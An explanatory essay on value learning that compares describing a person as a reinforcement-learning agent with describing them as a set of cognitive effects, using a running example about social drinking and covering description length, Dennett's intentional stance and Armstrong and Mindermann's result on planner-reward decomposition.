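# Is a human more simply described as a reinforcement-learning agent or as a collection of cognitive effects?

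## What are the two ways of describing a person, and why does the choice matter?

There are two broad ways to describe how a person behaves. An agent description treats the person as pursuing a goal. It contains a function that scores how good things are for the person and a procedure, usually an imperfect one, for getting what scores well. A mechanism description states directly how situations lead to actions, through the habits and mental shortcuts that psychologists catalogue, without referring to a goal. Economics developed mostly around agent descriptions, while much of the psychology of judgement since the 1970s has produced mechanism descriptions.

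Researchers in artificial intelligence compare describing a person as an agent with describing them as a collection of cognitive effects because some of them want machines that work out what people value by watching what they do. Learning systems tend to favour simple explanations of their data, so it matters which description is shorter, and only the agent description includes what the person wants. These researchers usually base the agent description on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, including reward that arrives long after the action that earned it. Cognitive effects are regular patterns in judgement or choice, such as loss aversion or the pull of immediate rewards.

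### One drink or three

Suppose a woman called Nora reliably stops at one drink when she is alone and has three when she is out with friends.

In one agent description, Nora values her health but gives in to social pressure, so the two extra drinks are mistakes. In another, she values company, enjoys drinking along as part of it, and chooses well on both kinds of evening. In the mechanism description, being with friends who are drinking causes her to have two more drinks. This description doesn't specify whether she is better or worse off for it.

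Alcohol researchers often report their findings in this last form. In the pilot study *Examination of social network members' influence on daily drinking*, which collected 417 morning reports, being around an acquaintance who was drinking, rather than one who was not, was associated with 1.75 more drinks that day (confidence interval 1.36 to 2.13). This correlation may partly arise because people seek out drinking company on days when they already plan to drink, which is itself an explanation in terms of goals.

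More detailed data do not obviously settle the matter either. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life* (Fridberg, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people answered questions on their smartphones during the evening itself. Drinkers were more likely to keep drinking at moments when they had company than when they were alone, and they reported more stimulation and reward from drinking with others. This fits the view that Nora simply likes her evenings out. But the same review also describes a cycle in which craving early in the evening leads to more drinking, and drinking leads to more craving, which sounds much more like someone losing control over what she wants.

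### Policies, reward functions and planners

Nora's policy is the rule that gives what she would do in every situation. Besides the two evenings above, it covers situations such as a wedding, a night with friends who have given up alcohol, or the week after a doctor's warning. Mathematically, it is a function, π, from states to actions. A state can include the whole history so far, so tonight's choice may depend on last night's.

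The standard way of splitting a policy into goals and everything else comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They start with an environment without a reward (a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another). They then add a reward function, R, which scores how good each action in each state is for the agent, from −1 to 1. A utility function scores outcomes instead. A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. If p(R) equals the person's policy, π, the pair reproduces the person's behaviour, and they call it compatible.

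The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher who has tried to learn human planners with neural networks, gave two examples in a conversation with the interviewer Daniel Filan. An overconfident planner selects actions that are unlikely to work because it overestimates their chances. Another person would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30, but when the thirtieth day arrives, they take the one chocolate immediately. The liking for chocolate is usually assigned to R and the change of mind to p.

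With some invented numbers, the three descriptions of Nora look like this.

| Description | Reward when alone (one drink, three drinks) | Reward with friends (one drink, three drinks) | How the action follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, values health | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | Alone, take the higher score; with friends, match the table |
| Agent, values company | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.8 | Always take the higher score |
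| Mechanism | none | none | One drink, plus two if friends are drinking |

In every row, the person has one drink alone and three in company. The health version has a simple reward function and a planner with an exception. The company version has the simplest possible planner, and the exception is in the reward function instead.

### From revealed preference to value learning

Until about 1900 economists largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and that utility measured that pleasure. Nobody could measure it accurately, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not fully adopt this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Samuelson wanted to get rid of utility, but *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how the research programme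 he started, revealed preference theory, produced tools for calculating it. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function yields demand that obeys the same restrictions. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct utility functions from a finite record of choices.

However, people's choices often violate the conditions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) described three shortcuts that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities. They judge by resemblance, judge by how easily examples come to mind, or start from a number at hand and adjust it. These shortcuts usually work, but when they fail, the errors are systematic and predictable. Many more such findings followed. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe this as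 a shift from generality to accuracy. Expected utility theory, which says that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, gives a prediction for any new choice once the utilities are known, but people do not actually choose this way. A list of heuristics and biases can be more accurate in the situations psychologists used to compile it, but it is hard to know which heuristic will dominate in a new situation.

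Calling a pattern a bias means judging it an error, which requires a standard for what the person ought to have chosen or believed. For a question of probability, the standard may come from mathematics. For Nora's third drink, it would have to come from what Nora wants, so a list of her biases would already contain part of an agent description. The term "cognitive effect" is neutral because it doesn't imply an error.

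Machine-learning researchers began with the economists' view. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) was an early statement of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, using an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour, rather than finding good behaviour for a given reward. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave methods for the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. Even in that case, a large set of reward functions will make any given policy optimal. For example, a function that scores everything at zero makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by as much as possible.

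Ng and Russell had in mind machines that learn a task from a demonstrator, and scientists who want to know what a natural system is optimising. A closely related use is value inference, which means working out what a person wants so that a machine can act on it. But people do not act optimally, so a method for inferring their values needs some account of how their behaviour departs from the optimum.

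### What it can mean to call a human a reinforcement-learning agent

At least three separate claims go under this description, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that behaviour looks as if it maximised something. Houthakker's and Afriat's results concern this claim, and they imply nothing about what goes on in anybody's head. The claim is also rather easy to satisfy, because so much depends on how finely one describes the options. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next day to keep her nerves down before an important meeting. She has contradicted herself if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if they are "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". Nora's choices also become consistent if "three drinks with friends"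 and "three drinks alone" count as different goods. With fine enough descriptions, almost any behaviour would fit some utility function.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows another of Thoma's characters, Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. A utility function fitted to this choice alone would imply that Sam likes wasabi, and would probably be poor at predicting what he eats next.

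A stronger claim is that behaviour factors into a planner and a reward function. On this view, a good theory of Nora separates what she wants from how she goes about getting it. Mathematically, some factoring always exists, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot identify the right one from behaviour alone. The claim therefore has content only if one factoring is better than the others for some other reason, perhaps because it is simpler or matches a real division inside the person.

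Another claim, about biology, is that the brain learns from a reward signal and makes actions more likely when good results have followed them. Suppose this is true of Nora, and that ten years of pleasant evenings have trained her to take another glass whenever a friend does. Reward then explains how she acquired the habit, but the habit itself could still be a simple rule, triggered by her friend taking another glass, that involves no goal at the time. Reinforcement learning allows this, because the policy a system learns may be an elaborate search through possible futures or a lookup table. Nor does goal-like behaviour require learning from reward, since an animal that has learned nothing and acts on instinct alone can behave as if it maximised its chances of survival.

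### Prediction and help

Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do, from inverse models, which infer beliefs, goals and desires from what people did. A bar owner deciding how much beer to order for Friday needs only a forward model. Any two descriptions that reproduce Nora's whole policy will give him the same figure, so he can use whichever is easier to work with. He may prefer an agent description because it is compact, even if he doesn't believe it.

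An AI assistant that arranges Nora's evenings, by contrast, needs to know what she values. If she values her health and gives way to pressure, it should probably suggest the cinema or book her an early train home. If she values company and chooses well, it should reserve the table. With the mechanism description, it can calculate how each plan would affect her intake, but it has no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower it. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the researcher Owain Evans gave a similar example: someone has promised to clean the house, but gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist. He asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Evans thought it was difficult, and perhaps impossible in general, to tell the two apart from behaviour.

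To test whether more data would help, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a thought experiment he called the easy goal inference problem. The machine has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to produce a reasonable account, even a rough one, of what the person wants. Christiano called this problem easy because he had removed every practical obstacle, but he still judged it wide open.

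His reason is that accuracy, which makes a model better in most of machine learning, is not enough to improve on a person's decisions. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine do exactly what the person would have done, which is enough for some purposes, such as matching a human expert at a task. But an assistant that is to do better than Nora must depart from her policy somewhere, and an accurate model of her behaviour doesn't determine where. That depends on the error model, the part of the description that marks some of her behaviour as mistaken and so determines what to discard and what to keep. For Christiano, this made the error model "the main affair". In the table above, the health version and the company version differ over whether Nora errs on Fridays, and the right advice depends on whether she does.

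The error models in use when Christiano wrote were very simple. A common one is noisy rationality, in which a person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βV), where V is the action's value to them and β sets how reliably they choose well. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and mistakes are random. Suppose that Nora prefers one drink to three whatever the company, and that these are her only options. Under this model, the probability that she has three drinks is below one half each Friday, so the probability that she has three on fifty Fridays in a row is below 1 in 2⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion. If she does, any sensible inference procedure using this model will conclude that she wants three. Shah made the same point to Filan with a coin that comes up tails every time, saying that a method assuming noisy rationality will infer that people wanted the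 result of a systematic mistake.

Christiano granted that a crude error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving. He doubted that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

The assistant could instead ask Nora on a Tuesday, when she is sober and has time to think, how she would like her Fridays to go. Nobody would have to list all her failings first, and this may well be the better course in practice. But it still relies on an error model, one that assumes her answers on Tuesday are trustworthy and her conduct on Friday is suspect. That assumption could be false, because people give the respectable answer when asked about their drinking, and some are wrong about what makes them happy.

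Christiano also doubted that the error model would be simple. He thought human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and that a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be "reproductive success", which is no use to an assistant. He did not expect describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be any easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour. If he is right, an agent description that is faithful to a real person may be only slightly shorter than a mechanism description, and could well be longer.

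## How can the simplicity of the two descriptions be measured and compared?

Checking Christiano's guess that a faithful agent description would be only a little shorter than a mechanism description requires a way to measure length. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The description length of a set of data is the number of bits needed to state a model, plus the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. The total can be large for a very simple model that leaves much of the data unexplained, or for a very accurate model that takes many bits to state.

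The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the trade-off with a picture in *Real Patterns* (1991). The picture has 900 dots, each black or white, so sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can send a much shorter message that gives the rule (ten black dots, then ten white, and so on) and lists the exceptions. More stray dots make the list longer, until the rule no longer shortens the message. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version. Naming the picture "F" would not count as a shorter description, because the sender and receiver must agree on a code before they see the picture, and a code with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names about 900 bits long.

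With human behaviour, probabilities take the place of the list of exceptions. A model gives each possible action a probability, p, and recording what the person actually did costs −log₂ p bits. An action with a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth costs three. The total is

L(model) + Σₜ −log₂ P(actionₜ | situationₜ, model),

where L(model) is the length of the model and the sum runs over all the recorded decisions.

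In an example with invented numbers, two models predict a long series of Nora's yes-or-no choices. Guessing would leave 1 bit of uncertainty per choice. The agent model takes 200 bits to state and leaves 0.80 bits per choice. The mechanism model takes 2,000 bits to state, because it lists many separate effects, and leaves 0.70 bits per choice.

| Decisions recorded | Agent model, total bits | Mechanism model, total bits |
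|---|---|---|
| 100 | 280 | 2,070 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| 18,000 | 14,600 | 14,600 |
| 100,000 | 80,200 | 72,000 |

The mechanism model predicts better throughout, but it saves only a tenth of a bit per decision, so it needs 18,000 decisions to make up for its extra 1,800 bits. If Nora made one such decision a week, that would take 346 years. If the same two models fitted everybody, 18 decisions from each of 1,000 people would be enough. Which description is simpler may therefore depend on how much behaviour is to be described.

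With enough data, the model that needs fewer extra bits to specify each decision gives the shorter total description, however long the model itself is. But in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the machine already has the human's complete policy. Any model that reproduces this policy exactly needs no extra bits, so only the length of the model matters.

### Shortest programs

The most general way to measure the length of a description is to write it as a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data, also called its algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper about agents that are part of the computation they act on, gives the standard definition, which for a string x comes to

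K_U(x) = min{|c| : U(c) = x}.

Here c is a program, |c| is its length, and U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so researchers compare descriptions within limited families of models.

A simplicity prior gives each model a weight of 2^(−ℓ) before any data arrive, where ℓ is the model's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then multiplies this weight by the probability the model gave to the data. The product is 2^(−L), where L is the total description length, so the most probable model is the one with the shortest total. In the invented example, the mechanism model's total is 200 bits shorter after 20,000 decisions, which makes it 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the agent model.

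Program length depends on the programming language. Moving from one universal machine to another changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant, because a program can begin with a translator for the other machine's language. The constant is the same for every string, so it matters less as data accumulate, but it could easily be larger than the difference between two descriptions of one person. If the language had built-in commands for habit and loss aversion, the mechanism model might shrink from 2,000 bits to 500 and catch up with the agent model after 3,000 decisions instead of 18,000. A language with a built-in planner would shorten the agent model in the same way. English is a bit like that language, since "she wants to win" is short only because hearers already know how people who want to win behave.

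Kolmogorov complexity also does not count how long a program takes to run. A program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation is short but would never finish in practice, while a trained neural network takes many more bits to write down but produces a move at once. The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to programs that need more time. A related measure by Leonid Levin adds one bit for each doubling of the running time. Counting running time could change the comparison for people. A planner that works through all of Nora's possible evenings may be short to write but slow to run, whereas the rule "take another glass when a friend does" is quick.

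### The intentional stance

Dennett compared the two kinds of description long before anyone put them into this form. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Between these is the design stance, in which someone predicts what a thing will do from how it is built to work. A psychologist's list of cognitive effects is probably closer to the design stance than to the physical stance.

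According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts an object as an intentional system if assuming that it behaves rationally gives useful predictions more efficiently than the alternatives do. He thought we could leave aside whether it "really" has beliefs.

If you throw a brick at someone, it is easy to predict that they will duck, but hopeless to predict it by tracing light from the brick through the eye and nerves to the muscles. Dennett also imagined a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a single rule. An observer could predict the computer's move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out a good chess move. But the grid's rule takes only a few lines to state and predicts every cell without error. Much of what the intentional stance saves here is therefore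 calculation, which a speed prior would take into account but a count of bits alone would not.

Dennett thought that the choice between a simpler pattern and a more accurate one depends on how much errors matter and how much effort one can put into prediction, so neither must be the right one. He described two people betting on the same series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction, and both can get rich. The choice between the two models of Nora is the same. Dennett thought that even two intentional descriptions of the same person could disagree about something as grave as whether she will kill herself and still be equally good over the long run, with no deeper fact to show which is right. If he was right, more data might not break a tie between the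 two models.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalized the comparison in *Agents and Devices*, starting with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The third example is a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. This network can play well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Even so, describing it mechanically requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, similarly argue that a system can act with intent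 without planning.

A device, in Orseau and colleagues' sense, is a function from the history of inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. This covers mechanism descriptions in general. An agent has a utility function and usually pursues it well: it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows in advance which device or which agent is the right one, so they took a weighted average over each family. The device mixture, M_d, adds up the probabilities that all the devices give to the observed actions, each multiplied by its prior weight. The agent mixture, M_g, does the same for all the utility functions and values of ε. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

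P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The negative logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigns to the data works much like a total description length. A family with many members divides its weight among them, so each gets only a small share, and this lengthens the description even when one member fits the data well.

They tried this on a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter moved a triangle around the grid, and the program calculated whether its path looked more like that of a device or an agent. A device chose each move based on what was in the cell in front of it and which way it had last moved. Six kinds of cell and four directions make 24 situations, each with four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or almost 300 trillion, fixed rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms,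 so lower is better, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changes goal on the way, agent can switch | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changes goal on the way, agent cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 |
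| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference between two scores gives the odds. For the circling path, the odds are more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. For the straight path, they are about 940 to one in favour of an agent. This result is much weaker because a simple device can also go straight and turn at a few walls. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all was good evidence of a goal.

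On the random path, the device description comes out 92% probable, but this means very little, because guessing blindly among four moves for 100 steps would have scored 138.63, better than both descriptions. Bayes' rule compares only the families it is given, so it can give one a high probability even when both fit poorly.

The path most relevant to people is perhaps the one where the triangle heads for one balloon and turns towards another before reaching it. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. People often change their minds. Nora might set off for home at ten and be back at the bar by quarter past, and whether she looks like an agent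 could depend on how much complexity a change of goal adds to the agent description.

The experiment has other limits. Its data contained no human behaviour, and it allowed only four possible goals, so two bits are enough to specify the triangle's. A person could have any of an enormous number of goals, most of them much harder to state than "the blue balloon". Orseau and colleagues also chose the families of agents and devices by hand. The agents chose moves using their position on a known map, while the devices used only the cell ahead and their last move. A device with a map, or an agent without one, might have scored quite differently.

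The most important limit of the length comparison is that it doesn't count the planner. The program solves the grid for each goal and works out the best move from every cell, but the agent description's length includes neither the code that does this nor the time it takes to run. In the invented example, suppose the agent model's 200 bits cover only Nora's goals, and her planner, with all its biases, takes another 1,000. The mechanism model would then catch up with the agent model after 8,000 decisions. If the planner took 2,000 bits, the mechanism model would be both shorter and more accurate from the start.

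Orseau and colleagues discussed the case where devices include every possible program, weighted by a simplicity prior. Some of these programs contain a planner, so any agent can be written as a device whose description is longer by at most the length of the interpreter that runs agents. With enough data, this fixed difference becomes unimportant. A speed prior weakens this guarantee because it also penalizes devices for running time. But if agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning, the penalty on devices may be so large that everything looks like an agent. As one possible correction, they suggested doubling the penalty on the length of goals by giving a utility function u the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). The factor of two seems arbitrary, and a different factor could give a different answer in a close case.

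### Measures since 2018

One objection is that behaviour can never show that something is not an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that every system can be interpreted as pursuing some goal perfectly rationally, given suitable beliefs. If its behaviour is deterministic, some goal and set of beliefs make that behaviour the only best choice. To construct such an interpretation, one supposes the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of success. They called the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and named Orseau and colleagues' method as one that would have to overcome it. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

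One reply is to use a simplicity prior, which gives a tiny weight to the goal of doing exactly what Nora does. That goal contains her whole policy, so it saves no bits over a mechanism description. But the theorem shows that the comparison depends entirely on the prior, since fit alone can't rule out any agent description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework can't yet favor one interpretation over another, and suspected that the answer might lie in the limits on real agents' memory and computation.

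MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the competing device description and measured how much better noisy rationality, with the best-fitting value of β, predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability of its choices is −0.50 under the goal hypothesis and −0.69 under guessing, so its goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

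This measure restricts which variables the utility function may depend on, rather than penalising its length. The researcher chooses the variables, and the result depends heavily on this choice. Suppose that Nora spends half her evenings alone and half with friends, and always has one drink when alone and three with friends. If her goal may depend only on the number of drinks, it predicts her drinking no better than a coin flip, and she scores zero. If it may depend on drinks and company together, she gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mentioned penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but that would again require choosing a language in which to measure their complexity.

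Other researchers think that no neutral choice exists. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior commitments about where its boundary lies, what causes its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. Ruling out this interpretation requires an extra principle, and they listed Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as one of several. Their argument is philosophical, and they left a formal proof for later work.

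In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly concluded that a score for goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They reached this conclusion by asking how finely to specify a goal, since a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Description length partly answers this question, because adding "this piece in particular" to the goal is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in predicting the mouse than it takes to state. That answer still depends on the description language and the set of observations, so it doesn't refute their main point.

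The two kinds of description can coincide even in a very simple experiment. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and try to find out which pays more. One model describes a participant as holding beliefs about the options and updating them by Bayes' rule. Another uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule from the psychology of conditioning, which moves an expectation part of the way towards each new result. Ostwald and colleagues showed that if the size of this step changes in the right way over time, the two models produce the same decisions. No amount of choice data from the task could then distinguish the models, so only their length or evidence from outside the task could. The paper compares such models by how probable each makes people's actual choices. This measures the second part of description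 length, but a penalty for the length of the model must be added to cover the first.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, used a trained agent instead of a programming language to measure complexity. Their system models what it observes as the actions of something similar to an agent that has already learned another task, with a penalty for every change to that agent's network. The penalty in effect measures another agent's complexity by its distance from the familiar one. They tested the system on a 15-by-15 grid where one agent headed for a corner and a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the system imitated the real agent far better than a random walk would and almost as well as the agent itself performed. But a random decoy is easy to reject, so a decoy that followed a fixed rule, such as turning at every wall, would have better tested whether the system could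 tell an agent from a mechanism.

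## Does simplicity single out what a person really wants?

Suppose an agent description of Nora is shorter than any mechanism description. An assistant built to help her would still need the right agent description, because many of them predict exactly the same evenings but differ on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the shortest one does not solve this problem.

As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the assistant already has Nora's whole policy, π, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. It also knows how the world responds to each action. It only has to split the policy into a compatible pair, a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π.

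### Any reward function fits any policy

Let R be any reward function, such as one that gives Nora a point whenever she loses her keys, and let p be a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair is compatible. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. It uses no fact about R or π, so it works for every reward function and every policy.

Nora's behaviour narrows the choice of planner slightly. It rules out any planner that could never produce her policy, such as one that orders a single drink under every reward function, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

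The same gap appears in Bayesian terms. The probability of Nora's behaviour, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour, the left-hand side has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann saw this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from facts about what is. Nora's behaviour is a fact, and what would be good for her is not contained in it.

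Results of this kind, which show that no method is guaranteed to do well without assumptions about the problem, are called No Free Lunch theorems. To show how much the assistant could lose, Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper about machines that receive false reward signals. In one of the paper's examples, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. If the sensor could be wrong in any way at all, the robot cannot tell whether its reading for showers or its reading for baking cakes is false. In the version about people, Nora's behaviour replaces the sensor reading, and her unknown planner replaces the fault.

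The theorem uses regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would have earned. Whatever policy ρ the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward function).

Everitt and colleagues proved this by pairing each reward function with its reverse. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between the most that any policy can earn, M, and the least, m. This gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under the reversed function, −R, the same policy earns −V and the best possible total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret. Both reward functions fit Nora's behaviour, so the assistant cannot exclude the one under which it does badly.

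*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two possible reward functions, each of which rewards being in a different state. Alternating between the states achieves half the attainable value under either function, and no policy can guarantee more. If the assistant had no idea whether Nora would rather spend her Fridays at home or out, the safest plan would be to alternate.

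This is a worst-case bound, and it matters only if we take every reward function seriously, even a far-fetched one that rewards Nora for losing her keys. The usual way around a No Free Lunch theorem is a simplicity prior, which gives far-fetched hypotheses very little weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this fails here. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) also thought this claim was the paper's real contribution, because the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

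### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann built three planner-reward pairs that reproduce any policy but say nothing sensible about what the person wants.

One planner-reward pair uses the planner from the proof above, called the indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function. The reward in this pair is zero for everything.

Another uses a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to the action the person takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, so the planner always acts as the person does.

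The last pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

For Nora's two kinds of evening, the pairs look like this.

| Pair | Reward when alone (one drink, three drinks) | Reward with friends (one drink, three drinks) | How the action follows |
|---|---|---|---|
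| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | One drink alone, three with friends, whatever the scores |
| Greedy planner, reward for what she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always take the higher score |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for what she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always take the lower score |

With so few situations, the greedy pair looks a lot like the Nora who values company, who also always takes the higher score. But in the rest of her life, the Nora who values company can still leave her keys in the bar, misjudge the walk home or order a dish she hates. The greedy pair gives her a point for each of these simply because she did them.

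The pairs also lead to absurd advice. With zero reward, no evening is better for Nora than any other, so the assistant might as well do nothing. With the greedy pair, she has never made a mistake, so the assistant should keep everything as it is. With the anti-greedy pair, she has always chosen the worst option open to her, so the assistant should make her do something else, no matter what. Her regret at each step is zero under the first two pairs and one point under the anti-greedy pair.

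### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument starts from the shortest compatible pair, whichever that is. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. In the indifferent pair, the planner returns π whatever the input, and the reward function is zero. In the greedy pair, the reward function scores 1 for the action π gives and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest score. The anti-greedy pair adds a couple of minus signs to the greedy pair.

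These extra instructions are at most c bits long, and c is the same for every person. Suppose the shortest pair for Nora takes a million bits and c is 300 bits, or about 40 characters of ordinary code. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,300 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest of all the pairs compatible with a person's policy, which is the paper's Proposition 7.

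"Among the shortest" means within c bits of the minimum, so pairs that meet this description can still differ in probability. Under a strict simplicity prior, a gap of 300 bits would be decisive. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate Nora's policy, the prior could still favour it overwhelmingly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum, but they argued for this informally and did not prove it.

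The proposition also depends on the programming language. It would be false in a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of four operations lengthens any pair by more than c bits. Three of the operations turn a pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth puts a minus sign on both of its parts. They call a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

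The proof takes only a few lines because the definition contains most of the conclusion. The claim that the languages we would actually use have a small c still needs defending. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the constant in the earlier draft could be large and asked for an upper bound, although they expected the central claim to survive. The published paper gives no number either. Still, the condition seems mild. A language would fail it only if ignoring an input, comparing two actions or changing a sign took a lot of code, and in ordinary programming languages each of these takes a line or two.

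But a reasonable language can still favor one pair over another. Suppose we add a short command for the human planner to an ordinary language. The four operations take no more bits than before, so the language is still reasonable, but the sensible pair is now much shorter and could be the shortest of all. The proposition guarantees only that the degenerate pairs would be at most c bits longer.

### The same person with the opposite goals

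Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair itself, whatever its length. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applied to −R, it reverses the sign twice:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

So if (p, R) is compatible with Nora's policy, (−p, −R) is too. Describing the second pair takes two extra minus signs. Reversing both signs again gives back the original pair, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits.

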